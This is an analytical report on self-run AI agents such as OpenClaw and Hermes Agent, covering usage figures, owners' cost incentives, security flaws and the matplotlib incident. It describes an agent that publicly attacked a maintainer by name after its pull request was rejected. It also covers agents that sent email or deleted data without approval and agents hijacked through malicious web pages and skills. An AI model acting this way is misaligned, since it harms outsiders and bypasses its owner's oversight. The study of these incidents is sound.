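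OpenClaw's handling of user identity remains a weak point for companies. Its *Identity and roles* describes each gateway as a single zone of trust, in which roles only organise people who already trust each other. People who do not trust each other should have separate gateways. A reviewer would also want to trace each run to the person or account that started it, which OpenClaw can record, but the setting is off by default.

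The log has improved since March but still leaves much out. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, it records which agent ran, which tools it used and how the run ended, and keeps these records for up to 30 days. It omits message text and command details, and the developers describe it as "not a lossless compliance archive". After an incident like Boyd's, the default log might show that a tool had run many times, but not what the agent had written, though the session transcript might show that. An agent with unrestricted access can presumably still reach the log.

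On 27 August OpenClaw had 647 public security advisories and Hermes had none, although outside organisations had recorded vulnerabilities in Hermes. These counts are weak evidence of which program is safer, because a project that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, concludes in *Agentic AI Enters Its Enterprise Execution Era* that OpenClaw is "not a turnkey solution" for companies.

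A company can still get much of what it wants from the same free download. The developers publish a hardened configuration that turns the sandbox on, gives unknown users no rights, keeps passwords in protected storage, records messages and sends monitoring data to an outside system. There is no separate edition for companies, so a private owner can use all of these features. If the owner runs `openclaw security audit`, it reports when the installation no longer matches these settings.

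## How many people run these agents, and on which models?

Nobody has counted the people who run agents at home. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are free downloads, so there are no sales figures, and most of what an installation does stays on its owner's machine. The available figures, one of which was too high by a factor of 88, are instead for GitHub stars, downloads, machines reachable from the open internet, accounts on a social network for agents, and tokens that pass through a model reseller.

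### Stars, downloads and visible machines

OpenClaw had about 372,800 GitHub stars in mid-May 2026, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw*, and 394,500 in mid-November, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw*. That gain of about 21,700 in six months is less than two days' growth at the average rate of 15,000 a day that Li and colleagues reported for the end of January. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* treated the program in August as half forgotten, but the tokens it used on OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, rose by about two-thirds between May and December.

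A project's GitHub star count can differ widely from its number of users, because someone who stars a project may never install it, and an owner who followed a video tutorial may have no GitHub account. Stars are also a poor guide to business use. Li and colleagues note that LangGraph, with about 30,000 stars, was running in production at 400 companies.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they count the same people repeatedly. The Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.2 million downloads a week in February 2026 from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. An owner adds to that number with every update they install, and so do automated systems that download the package to test other software.

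For April 2026, Li and colleagues list more than three million monthly users and more than 500,000 running installations in over 80 countries. They collected these figures from other trackers rather than measuring them. It is hard to see how anyone could have counted three million users, since even the foundation could at most count the machines that check for updates.

The 500,000 figure probably comes from internet scans, because Li and colleagues give the same number for installations reachable from the open internet in late March. Scans count machines that respond to requests from the open internet, including rented servers their owners have forgotten, but miss laptops behind home routers. In February the security company SecurityScorecard had found about 15,200 exposed OpenClaw control panels, which Weidener and colleagues mention as a security problem. OpenClaw spread quickly in March,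 especially in China, but a thirtyfold difference in under two months suggests that the two scans counted different things.

It therefore seems plausible that there were hundreds of thousands of installations in spring 2026. It is much less certain how many people installed them and how many still run one.

### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post and humans can only read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat feature could bring them back to the site every few hours. Within three days, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

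The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, and looked inside. *Hacking Moltbook* reported about 17,000 human owners behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts, and one researcher showed that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of them. The site also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending a short web request.

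The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading. If a few scripts created most of the accounts, the typical owner may have had only one or two agents. The figure of 17,000 also isn't the number of people who ran OpenClaw at the time. Many OpenClaw owners presumably never joined Moltbook, and some people who did join may have used a script with no model behind it.

Counting only active accounts gives much smaller numbers. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) sampled 68,228 posts from the first 12 days and removed the 58 per cent that were automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The remaining posts came from 4,217 agents, when Moltbook listed 2.45 million. The sample covered less than a tenth of all posts, so the full number of active agents was higher. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later found about 185,000 active agents in more than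 four million posts. In June, Moltbook's front page listed about 207,000 "human-verified" agents and 2.9 million registered ones. Meta had bought the site in March, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

### How much of Moltbook did humans prompt?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about lobsters and writing manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to determine how much of this came from the agents alone. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent told to post by a person should do so at irregular times.

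Li used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One that posts four times within half an hour and then waits until the next day scores well over 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent into the human-influenced group, and 29.9 per cent in between.

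The famous posts fit this pattern. Li traced six popular themes to the accounts that first raised them, and none of those accounts clearly posted at regular intervals. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, came from the instructions Moltbook gave every agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the early data. They posted nearly all of these on a single day, often within seconds of each other on the same post.

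The percentages are less secure than these individual findings. Li's main evidence for the method is that irregular accounts returned first after the shutdown, since a person had to log each agent back in. But the paper also explains a rise in regular posting after the restart by saying that some agents needed no such help, which conflicts with the first explanation. The timing groups were also not associated with promotional language or with the kind of person who owned the account. Li concludes that the signals measure different things, but this also means that the other two don't support the timing method. An earlier study that Weidener and colleagues reviewed found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

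Even perfect timing data could not show whether the owner or the agent chose the words. An owner can schedule an agent to praise a cryptocurrency every four hours, and the account will look autonomous. Another owner may wake an agent at odd times but let it write what it likes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that every agent on the site works from files its owner wrote, and that some files give the agent far more latitude than others. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom DW quoted, expected prompts to range from "post about whatever you want" to a set topic, and argued that comments arrived too fast for humans to have written them word for word. He is probably right about most comments, though a person with a script could also post prepared text quickly.

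### What OpenRouter's totals measure

OpenRouter has the best public data on which models people use for agents they run themselves. With one account, an owner can send requests to hundreds of models hosted by various companies. OpenRouter ranks apps by token use, and Hermes Agent and OpenClaw lead its list of personal agents. Its page for Hermes Agent showed 56.8 trillion tokens across 572 models in mid-November 2026, and its page for OpenClaw showed 10.5 trillion across 504 models in early December.

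The pages label these figures "total tokens", but they appear to cover about a month. The Hermes total later fell to 52.9 trillion, which a lifetime total could not do. OpenRouter also gives a shorter-term figure for Hermes of 1.75 trillion, apparently for one day, which would come to 52.5 trillion over 30 days. The tracking site CodeSOTA (2026) labels the same totals as 30-day figures.

Measured in tokens, use has grown quickly. Captain Jack Smith, in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*, recorded 9.9 trillion tokens for Hermes and 6.25 trillion for OpenClaw on 26 May. The Hermes figure has since grown more than fivefold.

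It is still hard to estimate the number of owners from token totals. OpenClaw's default heartbeat runs every 30 minutes, or 1,440 times in 30 days. If each run takes 100,000 tokens, an agent that does nothing else uses 144 million tokens a month, and OpenClaw's 10.5 trillion would correspond to about 73,000 agents. If owners have cut each run to 5,000 tokens, the same total would correspond to almost 1.5 million agents. CodeSOTA's August figures for Hermes work out at about 98,000 tokens per request, close to the higher figure. Hermes's lead over OpenClaw may also be smaller in people than in tokens, because *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports complaints from some users that Hermes uses more tokens for the same work.

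### Which models the agents use

The table adds up the ten most-used models on each of the two OpenRouter pages by developer, in trillions of tokens.

| Developer | OpenClaw, early December | Hermes Agent, mid-November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 2.91 | 23.57 |
| StepFun | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| MiniMax | 1.41 | 3.27 |
| Z.ai | 0.69 | 3.46 |
| Upstage | not in top ten | 3.91 |
| Nvidia | 0.35 | 2.00 |
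| OpenAI | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic | not in top ten | 1.32 |

GPT-6 Luna was the only OpenAI model in OpenClaw's top ten, and it came last, with about 1 per cent of the total. For Hermes, it came eighth and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came tenth. The other models all come from developers that have released open-weight models: four Chinese companies, Nvidia in the United States and Upstage in South Korea.

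Some models on the list may not be open-weight. OpenRouter's usage pages don't show which models have published weights, and a developer can sell access to a model before releasing its weights, or without ever releasing them. The most-used model for OpenClaw, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, is labelled a preview, so its weights may not have been published. It is clear, though, that these owners mostly chose models from companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

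Findings from OpenRouter's app rankings hold only for use that OpenRouter can see. According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, an app appears in the rankings only if its requests carry a label that identifies it, and a developer can register a new app as hidden. So whether an app appears is mainly up to whoever writes the framework, though an owner can remove the label by changing the code.

OpenRouter's customers are also unlikely to be typical. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) counted more than five million developers on the platform and attributed the rise of open models there to low cost and flexibility. Aubakirova and Midha work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, but their explanation is plausible because someone who pays for each token and runs an agent all night has good reason to look for a cheap model.

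Owners who prefer OpenAI or Anthropic can avoid OpenRouter. InfoQ reports that OpenClaw 2.0 looks for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions already on the owner's computer, along with keys for direct access to a provider and locally installed models. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* lists similar routes for Hermes, though a Claude subscriber needs extra usage credits. A person who already pays for ChatGPT has little reason to buy OpenAI's tokens again through a reseller. OpenAI may therefore have a large share of all self-run agents despite its low rank on OpenRouter, but there are no public figures that show whether it does.

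### Rented open-weight models and models at home

When an owner selects a DeepSeek model on OpenRouter, the request goes to a data centre, where DeepSeek or another company that hosts the model processes it and charges for it. Unlike closed models such as Claude, DeepSeek's models have published weights that several hosts can offer, so an owner whom one host turns away may find the identical model elsewhere. When owners run a model on their own hardware, no host is involved and their use does not appear in OpenRouter's totals.

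Sales of small computers are poor evidence that people run models at home. Willison (2026) quoted a Telegraph report that shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes very small, cheap computers, had risen 30 per cent in two days on talk of using them for OpenClaw. But a Raspberry Pi can run the gateway as long as the model runs elsewhere, and the same is true of many of the Mac minis that hobbyists bought.

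Running the model is harder, mainly because of memory. A model's parameters must fit in fast memory, and at a common level of compression each one takes about half a byte. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 15 gigabytes, plus several more for the text it is processing. A good gaming graphics card or a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of shared memory can provide that. When Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is in both top tens, it put the model at about 500 billion parameters. At the same compression, that model would need around 250 gigabytes, which requires a very expensive workstation or several linked machines.

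An agent's long prompts make this harder. A heartbeat that carries 100,000 tokens of history needs more memory and can keep a home computer busy for minutes before the model produces a word. Most owners who run everything at home therefore probably use smaller models than those in the table, with shorter histories. This limit is loosening as hardware and small models improve each year, but there is no reliable count of how many people have overcome it.

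### What owners use them for, and how many are businesses

Accounts of how owners use their agents agree on the ordinary tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) mentions writing code, sorting email and managing a calendar. *Agents Unleashed* adds reminders and summaries of messages. A collection of more than 30 examples that the Openclaw Newsletter promoted also includes social media and financial trading, where an agent deals with strangers or with money. These accounts list things people have tried and don't show which uses are common. Even a rare use could involve many outsiders, since one agent that posts on social media may write to more of them in a day than a hundred agents that manage calendars.

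The number of owners that are businesses is even harder to establish. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had no Fortune 500 customers in April 2026, but a foundation that gives its software away has no customers in the usual sense, and employees who install it without permission would not be counted. They also report more than 180 start-ups around OpenClaw, such as hosting services and skill developers, with combined revenue above $320,000 a month. That averages less than $1,800 each, which looks more like a market of freelancers and very small firms than a corporate one.

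Freelancers and small firms also use OpenClaw themselves, for example to find potential clients. OpenRouter counts their tokens in the same total as hobbyists' tokens, so some of the growth since May could come from people who use the agent to earn a living.

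## Do running costs and owners' own losses restrain them?

People who run agents at home pay for the tokens their agents use, and if an agent deletes a file or leaks a password, its owner is usually the first to suffer. Both give owners a reason to limit their agents, even without an auditor or insurer. How much this protects other people depends on how large the bills and losses are, and on whether the precautions that save owners money also keep others safe.

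### The owner's decision

A careful owner will run an agent if its benefit exceeds its running costs plus the expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical agent saves its owner time worth $120 a month and uses $40 of tokens. It also has a 2 per cent chance each month of costing the owner $1,000, perhaps because someone steals a password through it. The expected loss is $20 (0.02 × $1,000), so the owner is on average $60 a month better off and runs the agent.

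Suppose the agent also has a 1 per cent chance each month of doing $10,000 of harm to a stranger, and nobody will make the owner pay for it. The stranger's expected loss is $100 a month, which is $40 more than the owner's $60 gain. The owner doesn't bear that loss, so the decision to run the agent stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to precautions. Imagine a setting that removes both risks but costs the owner $30 a month in interruptions. It would prevent $120 of expected losses, but only $20 of that would have fallen on the owner, so the owner leaves it off. If the interruptions cost only $15, the owner would switch it on out of self-interest, which would also protect the stranger.

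Real owners don't know these probabilities and have to go by what they notice. A token bill arrives every month, but a loss with a 2 per cent monthly chance happens about once in four years, so an owner may run an agent for a long time before learning of the risk. We therefore expect owners to react more to the bill than to the risk, even when the two cost them similar amounts.

### What OpenClaw users write about

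In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what OpenClaw users care about and whether they get it. They found about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or either of its earlier names. A language model picked out 187,479 in which people described using the program themselves or trying to. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini labelled each of these with the main value at stake, the part of the agent concerned, whether the agent had satisfied the value, and any result for the user. They dropped those without a valid label, which left 73,093.

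Six people, working in pairs, checked the labels on 400 posts. Depending on the type of label, the two members of a pair agreed 82 to 98.8 per cent of the time, and the model's accuracy was between 90 and 99.4 per cent. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the checkers saw its labels before making their own decisions and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to work out the coding rules. The model was also less reliable on rare categories.

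Autonomy was the most common value, at 19.9 per cent of posts, followed by dependability (19.8 per cent), affordability (14 per cent), careful use of resources (8.9 per cent) and making the program usable by ordinary people (8.3 per cent). Ma and colleagues sorted all 21 values into six groups, and the table gives the share of posts in each group that described the value as satisfied.

| Group | What it covers | Satisfied |
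| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous operation | The user's goals and peace of mind while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it uses | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and the user can repair it | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What it can access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
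| Equitable access | Who is able to use it | 42.8% |

These users were mostly pleased with what the agent could do by itself, but much less so with its reliability and cost. Of the 18 parts of an agent that the posts discussed, the tracking of each run's usage and cost did worst, at 35.3 per cent.

Users posted more about cost than about risk, which is consistent with the idea that owners notice bills more than risks. Of the 44,767 posts that reported a result for the user, 6,955 were mainly about cost and 1,026 were about harm, or the clear prospect of harm, to the user's data or systems. This ratio of nearly seven to one overstates the difference, because posts about access and security often reported no result. Of all posts, 13 per cent concerned what the agent consumed and 8.2 per cent concerned what it could reach. Posts about risk also tended to describe the access a user had granted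 and seldom any resulting damage.

The study had no result category that covered harm to other people, so it can't show how often owners worried about the people their agents wrote to.

### Changing the model instead of stopping

To find out how users reacted to problems, one member of Ma's team closely read 240 excerpts. Ma and colleagues conclude that repeated failure rarely ended use. The users in these excerpts mostly kept the agent and switched to another model or host, or gave it easier work. One planned to replace a Qwen model with Google's Gemma, and to move to a cloud service if that failed too. Another went back to an older version of OpenClaw to wait for improvements.

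This finding has weaker support than the percentages. Only about 40 of the 240 excerpts came from posts about dependability, and the paper gives no count of people who stopped. People who have given up on a program also have little reason to keep posting about it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the owner's calculation. A failed task lowers the benefit, but an owner usually loses less by trying another model than by giving up an assistant that took days to set up.

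When the agent worked well, users tended to give it more access. One user was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card linked to real money. Owners benefit more from a more capable agent, so they will tolerate a larger bill and more risk. The technical failures that held back AutoGPT in 2023 have eased, which weakens one of the main reasons to restrict an agent.

Users also complained about the work of supervising the agent. Posts on this subject were mostly negative in all six groups, and users described the value at stake as satisfied in only 29.4 per cent of posts overall. Owners can reduce this work immediately by supervising less, but unlike switching to a cheaper model, that can leave other people worse off.

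All these percentages describe posts rather than a sample of owners. One user could have written dozens of the posts, and contented owners who never visit Reddit are left out. The posts also come from the first three months of OpenClaw's popularity, when many people were still struggling to install it.

### Regret over a sent email

Owners may also hold an agent back because it acts in their name and could embarrass them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, checking an assignment before submission, and writing and sending an email to a professor. The documents were made up, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

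The students most strongly wanted the agent to ask before acting on the email task, where their average rating was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Their trust was also lowest on that task, at 3.10. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a final check.

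Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. They argue that the students objected because the email reached another person and couldn't be taken back, since the assignment check had higher stakes and caused no such reaction. But the check only produced advice, which the student could ignore. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and 20 computer science students can't represent owners in general.

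The result is still encouraging, because outgoing messages are one of the main ways an agent can harm outsiders. If owners want to approve these messages to protect themselves, they will protect the recipients too. The motive is probably stronger when an email goes to a professor who knows the student and will remember a strange message than when it goes to a stranger who can't tell whose agent wrote it.

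Owners may also behave differently once the novelty has worn off. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft security assessment which found that most OpenClaw users chose "allow always", which stops the agent from asking for approval before each action of a given type. One of the Reddit users wanted to know how to stop his Mac mini from repeatedly requesting permission for things he had already told it to do. Another had a single rule, that no message went out without a human's approval, and seemed happy with it.

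These findings are compatible because the students judged a single email in a session of about 45 minutes, while an owner who approves every command may face dozens of requests a day. Requiring approval only for outgoing messages interrupts owners much less often, so they are more likely to keep the rule.

### What an idle agent costs

Running costs restrain an owner most when the agent costs money without doing anything useful. One Reddit user complained of "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day", or one every 30 minutes, which is OpenClaw's default. Sonnet is one of Anthropic's mid-priced models. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the heartbeat runs even if the owner has never written a checklist, in which case the model decides what to do.

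If each heartbeat sends the model 20,000 tokens, the agent sends 960,000 tokens a day and 28.8 million in 30 days. The table shows the cost of this for four models, along with the cost of a lean set-up that sends 5,000 tokens each time and one that resends a long conversation of 100,000. The costs exclude the model's replies, which are very short when nothing needs attention, and any discount for repeated text. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing* and, for the open-weight model, from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

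| Model and price per million input tokens | 5,000 tokens per heartbeat | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, $8 | $57.60 | $230.40 | $1,152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, $4 | $28.80 | $115.20 | $576 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2 | $14.40 | $57.60 | $288 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.15 off-peak | $1.08 | $4.32 | $21.60 |

DeepSeek charges double at peak times. In September, its *Models & Pricing* listed 35 peak hours a week. If these hours still apply, the $4.32 rises to about $5.20 for an agent that runs around the clock.

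Anthropic's customers can also save money through caching, in which the provider stores the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins the same way. The cache lasts either five minutes or one hour. If heartbeats run every 30 minutes, the five-minute cache always expires before the next one. Storing text in it costs 25 per cent more than ordinary input, so an owner who uses it for idle heartbeats on Opus 5.5 pays $144 a month instead of $115. With the one-hour cache, the monthly cost falls to about $6 if the whole prompt stays the same between heartbeats. Some of the prompt usually changes, so a real bill would be higher.

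These prices make a large difference to the hypothetical owner. With Opus 5.5 and no caching, idle heartbeats alone cost $115 a month, while the agent's benefit is $120. After the expected loss of $20, the owner is $15 a month worse off and has to change something. With DeepSeek, the same heartbeats cost about $4, and the owner gains almost $96 after the same expected loss. The risk to the stranger stays the same, or rises if the cheaper model makes more mistakes.

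Some ways of saving money also limit the agent. An owner who lets it wake only between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. cuts its heartbeats from 48 to 26 a day, and the agent no longer starts work on its own at night. Using a fresh session for each heartbeat saves even more and keeps old private conversations out of the prompt. But switching from Opus 5.5 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cuts the price of input by about 96 per cent and lets the agent stay just as active.

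Falling prices weaken this restraint further. At the GPT-4 price that Xiao used for AutoGPT in 2023, the 28.8 million tokens would have cost $864, 200 times the DeepSeek figure.

Owners often learn what they have spent only afterwards. According to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, the software can show an estimate, but one Reddit user who had set an alert at 40,000 tokens still saw messages that used more than 100,000. Ma and colleagues recommend a limit that the agent cannot exceed. Owners who pay DeepSeek directly have something close to this, because the company deducts its fees from a prepaid balance.

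A cost ceiling limits how much an agent does, but not how harmful any one action is. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, the input for a 20,000-token step costs about a third of a cent, whether the agent is checking the weather or sending a damaging email.

### Losses from security failures

Security failures can cost an owner far more than a month's tokens. The simplest failure is leaving the agent's control panel open to the internet. Li and colleagues list more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations as reachable from outside in late March 2026. Of these, more than 30,000 had serious security weaknesses, and attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 through known flaws. The 15,000 figure may partly repeat SecurityScorecard's February count of exposed control panels.

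Accounts differ on who was to blame. A Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues said that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone who found the machine's address into the control panel. Li and colleagues, drawing on three security assessments, say that the panel by default accepted connections only from the same computer, and that owners often opened it to outside connections by mistake when they used a rented server or the packaging software Docker. Three professional assessments are better evidence than one post, though the default may have differed between versions or installation methods.

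Keeping the panel closed did not necessarily protect owners. CVE-2026-25253, a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let a malicious web page take control of the agent if its owner just opened the page in a browser. The attacker could then use whatever access the owner had given the agent. Li and colleagues may have combined two flaws under this number, but both allowed this kind of takeover.

Other owners installed malicious skills themselves. In early February, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Some stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and others gave attackers lasting access to the computer. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. Later reports put the total at 1,184, but that figure comes from a wider search of a registry that had grown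 to more than 40,000 skills by April, so it doesn't mean the share of malicious skills had tripled. Neither count measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

One of the malicious skills looked like a weather assistant and stole the keys that owners use to pay for API models. A thief with such a key can run up a bill in the owner's name. OpenClaw made the theft easier by keeping keys in an unencrypted text file. Its developers now offer protected storage, but the owner has to set it up.

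An agent can also destroy its owner's data without any attacker, for example by emptying an inbox it was only supposed to sort. An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" may exist only in the conversation, and the framework can lose it when it summarises older messages. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents delete mail or files by mistake. Owners who lose mail this way know what happened and have a strong reason to remove the agent's permission to delete, whereas those whose passwords leak may never connect the theft with a skill they installed weeks earlier.

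### What the developers fixed

OpenClaw's developers publish a notice, called a security advisory, for each security flaw they confirm. Totals from different months are consistent when read in date order, though they can look contradictory otherwise.

| Advisories published by | Total | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 February 2026 | 73 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 28 February | 223 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
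| 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 15 May | 602 | *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* |
| 27 August | 647 | OpenClaw's developers |

The first three totals come from *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), which attributes the first 73 advisories to a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, while the developers were still adding fixes for the first group. Li and colleagues mention only "100+" advisories by April because they relied on public trackers, which have different inclusion rules. They also count just over ten entries in the international CVE catalogue, where many of the advisories had no number of their own.

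The developers published 132 advisories in the month to 15 May, but only 45 in the next 15 weeks. The code may have become safer, or researchers may have moved on to newer projects, and the totals alone don't show which.

Most of the flaws were fixed: *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) traced 472 of the 602 advisories to a code change that repaired the problem. The other 130 may also have been fixed without the study finding the matching change. Several early flaws were in the approval feature itself. Some let the agent run a different command from the one its owner had approved, so even careful owners had less protection than they thought. OpenClaw now ties each approval to one exact command, which appears to address this, and ClawHub's security scans offer some protection against malicious skills.

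The developers did all this without corporate customers who could refuse to buy. Pressure from public critics, outside researchers and worried users seems to have been enough to get flaws fixed, but it has not changed the defaults that owners find convenient. New installations still run commands without a sandbox or approvals.

### Whether owners changed their habits

A fix helps only the owners who install it. In late March, nearly two months after the first advisories, attackers could still enter thousands of installations by known routes. Li and colleagues don't say how many were running old versions and how many had unsafe settings, but in both cases the owners had not acted on the warnings.

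Little evidence suggests that bad news drove people away. OpenClaw's growth in GitHub stars slowed to under 1,000 a day after 24 March, as coverage of its security problems increased. But a boom in China ended at about the same time, and OpenClaw's token use on OpenRouter kept growing. Measuring how much owners learn from a loss would require following the same owners before and after it, and no study has done this.

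Some owners did take precautions. One Reddit user put the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach his files, and another planned to use only models on his own hardware for private material. Like the hobbyists' separate Mac minis, these steps protect only the owner. If a rented server costs the invented owner $10 a month and cuts his expected loss from $20 to $2, his gain rises from $60 to $68, while the stranger's expected loss stays at $100. The owner may then feel safe enough to let the agent send messages without approval. If that doubles the risk to the stranger, their combined loss grows from the original $40 a month to $132, though the owner still gains $68.

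## What harm have self-run agents done to other people?

The best-documented case of a self-run agent harming an outsider involves Matplotlib, a free library that scientists and engineers use to draw charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to its code through GitHub by submitting a pull request, which volunteer maintainers review. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a pull request with a small change. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking him by name.

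### The matplotlib case

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) recounted that it opened a pull request meant to make the code slightly faster, in response to an issue the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, recognised the author as an AI agent and closed the request.

Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh also gave a reason specific to this issue. He had left the code for a beginner, who could learn from writing it and perhaps stay with the project. He had found the possible improvement himself, and describing and measuring it took him longer than writing the code would have.

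On 11 February the agent commented under the closed request, linking to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. In the comment, it wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. According to the AI Incident Database's listing for OpenClaw, the agent had researched Shambaugh, and the article included claims he disputed. The agent later posted an apology but left the article online, and it kept sending code to other projects. The maintainers eventually decided the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from a human either.

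About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. This is his own impression of a discussion about himself, but it suggests that the article did some damage. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the story, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect, whereas nobody yet knew whose agent MJ Rathbun was.

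### What the activity record and the owner show

The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's analysis of the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours in. Nobody works like that for 59 hours, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the activity record can't show what the owner typed to the agent in private, and neither can the timing of posts on Moltbook.

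The owner came forward anonymously about a week after the article and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of its reach. The owner had told it to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, fix bugs, answer comments and write a blog. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

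By this account, the owner supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the owner wrote "you should act more professional" and left the agent running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

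The evidence is much better for some of these points than for others.

| Point | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The account sent the code and linked to the article | Public records on GitHub and the agent's website |
| Software ran the account for most of the 59 hours | Times of activity on GitHub |
| The agent used models from several providers | The owner's word |
| The personality file, SOUL.md, read as published | Copies from the owner and the agent largely match, but the owner could post to the agent's website |
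| The owner neither ordered nor read the article | The owner's word, and comments by the agent |

The last point is the most disputed. The owner's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this stands between two denials, and "did" is probably a slip for "did not". The agent wrote that its owner's guidance came only after the incident, but its account is unreliable because it also claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself.

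In a later post, also reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the owner directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an agent. He pointed out that the agent had produced long posts, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could. That is good evidence that a model wrote the text, but a model would have written just as fast if the owner had asked for the article. The owner's week of silence and continued anonymity count against the view that the agent acted alone. The odds are a reasonable guess by someone who studied the case closely, but nothing published so far settles the matter.

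The owner's admissions are easier to believe than the denials, because someone trying to look good would be unlikely to invent embarrassing details like the instruction to stop asking. If the admissions are true, the owner set up an agent that could publish anything about anyone and chose not to check what it wrote.

### Which restraints were missing

Nobody had to approve the article before it went online. Using an isolated machine limited the owner's potential losses but not Shambaugh's, as one would expect from an owner who considers only his own risks. The published SOUL.md contains no instruction to check before acting in public. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the line "Don't stand down". Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use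 to get around a model's safety training. A less combative file might have made the article less likely but could not have ruled it out.

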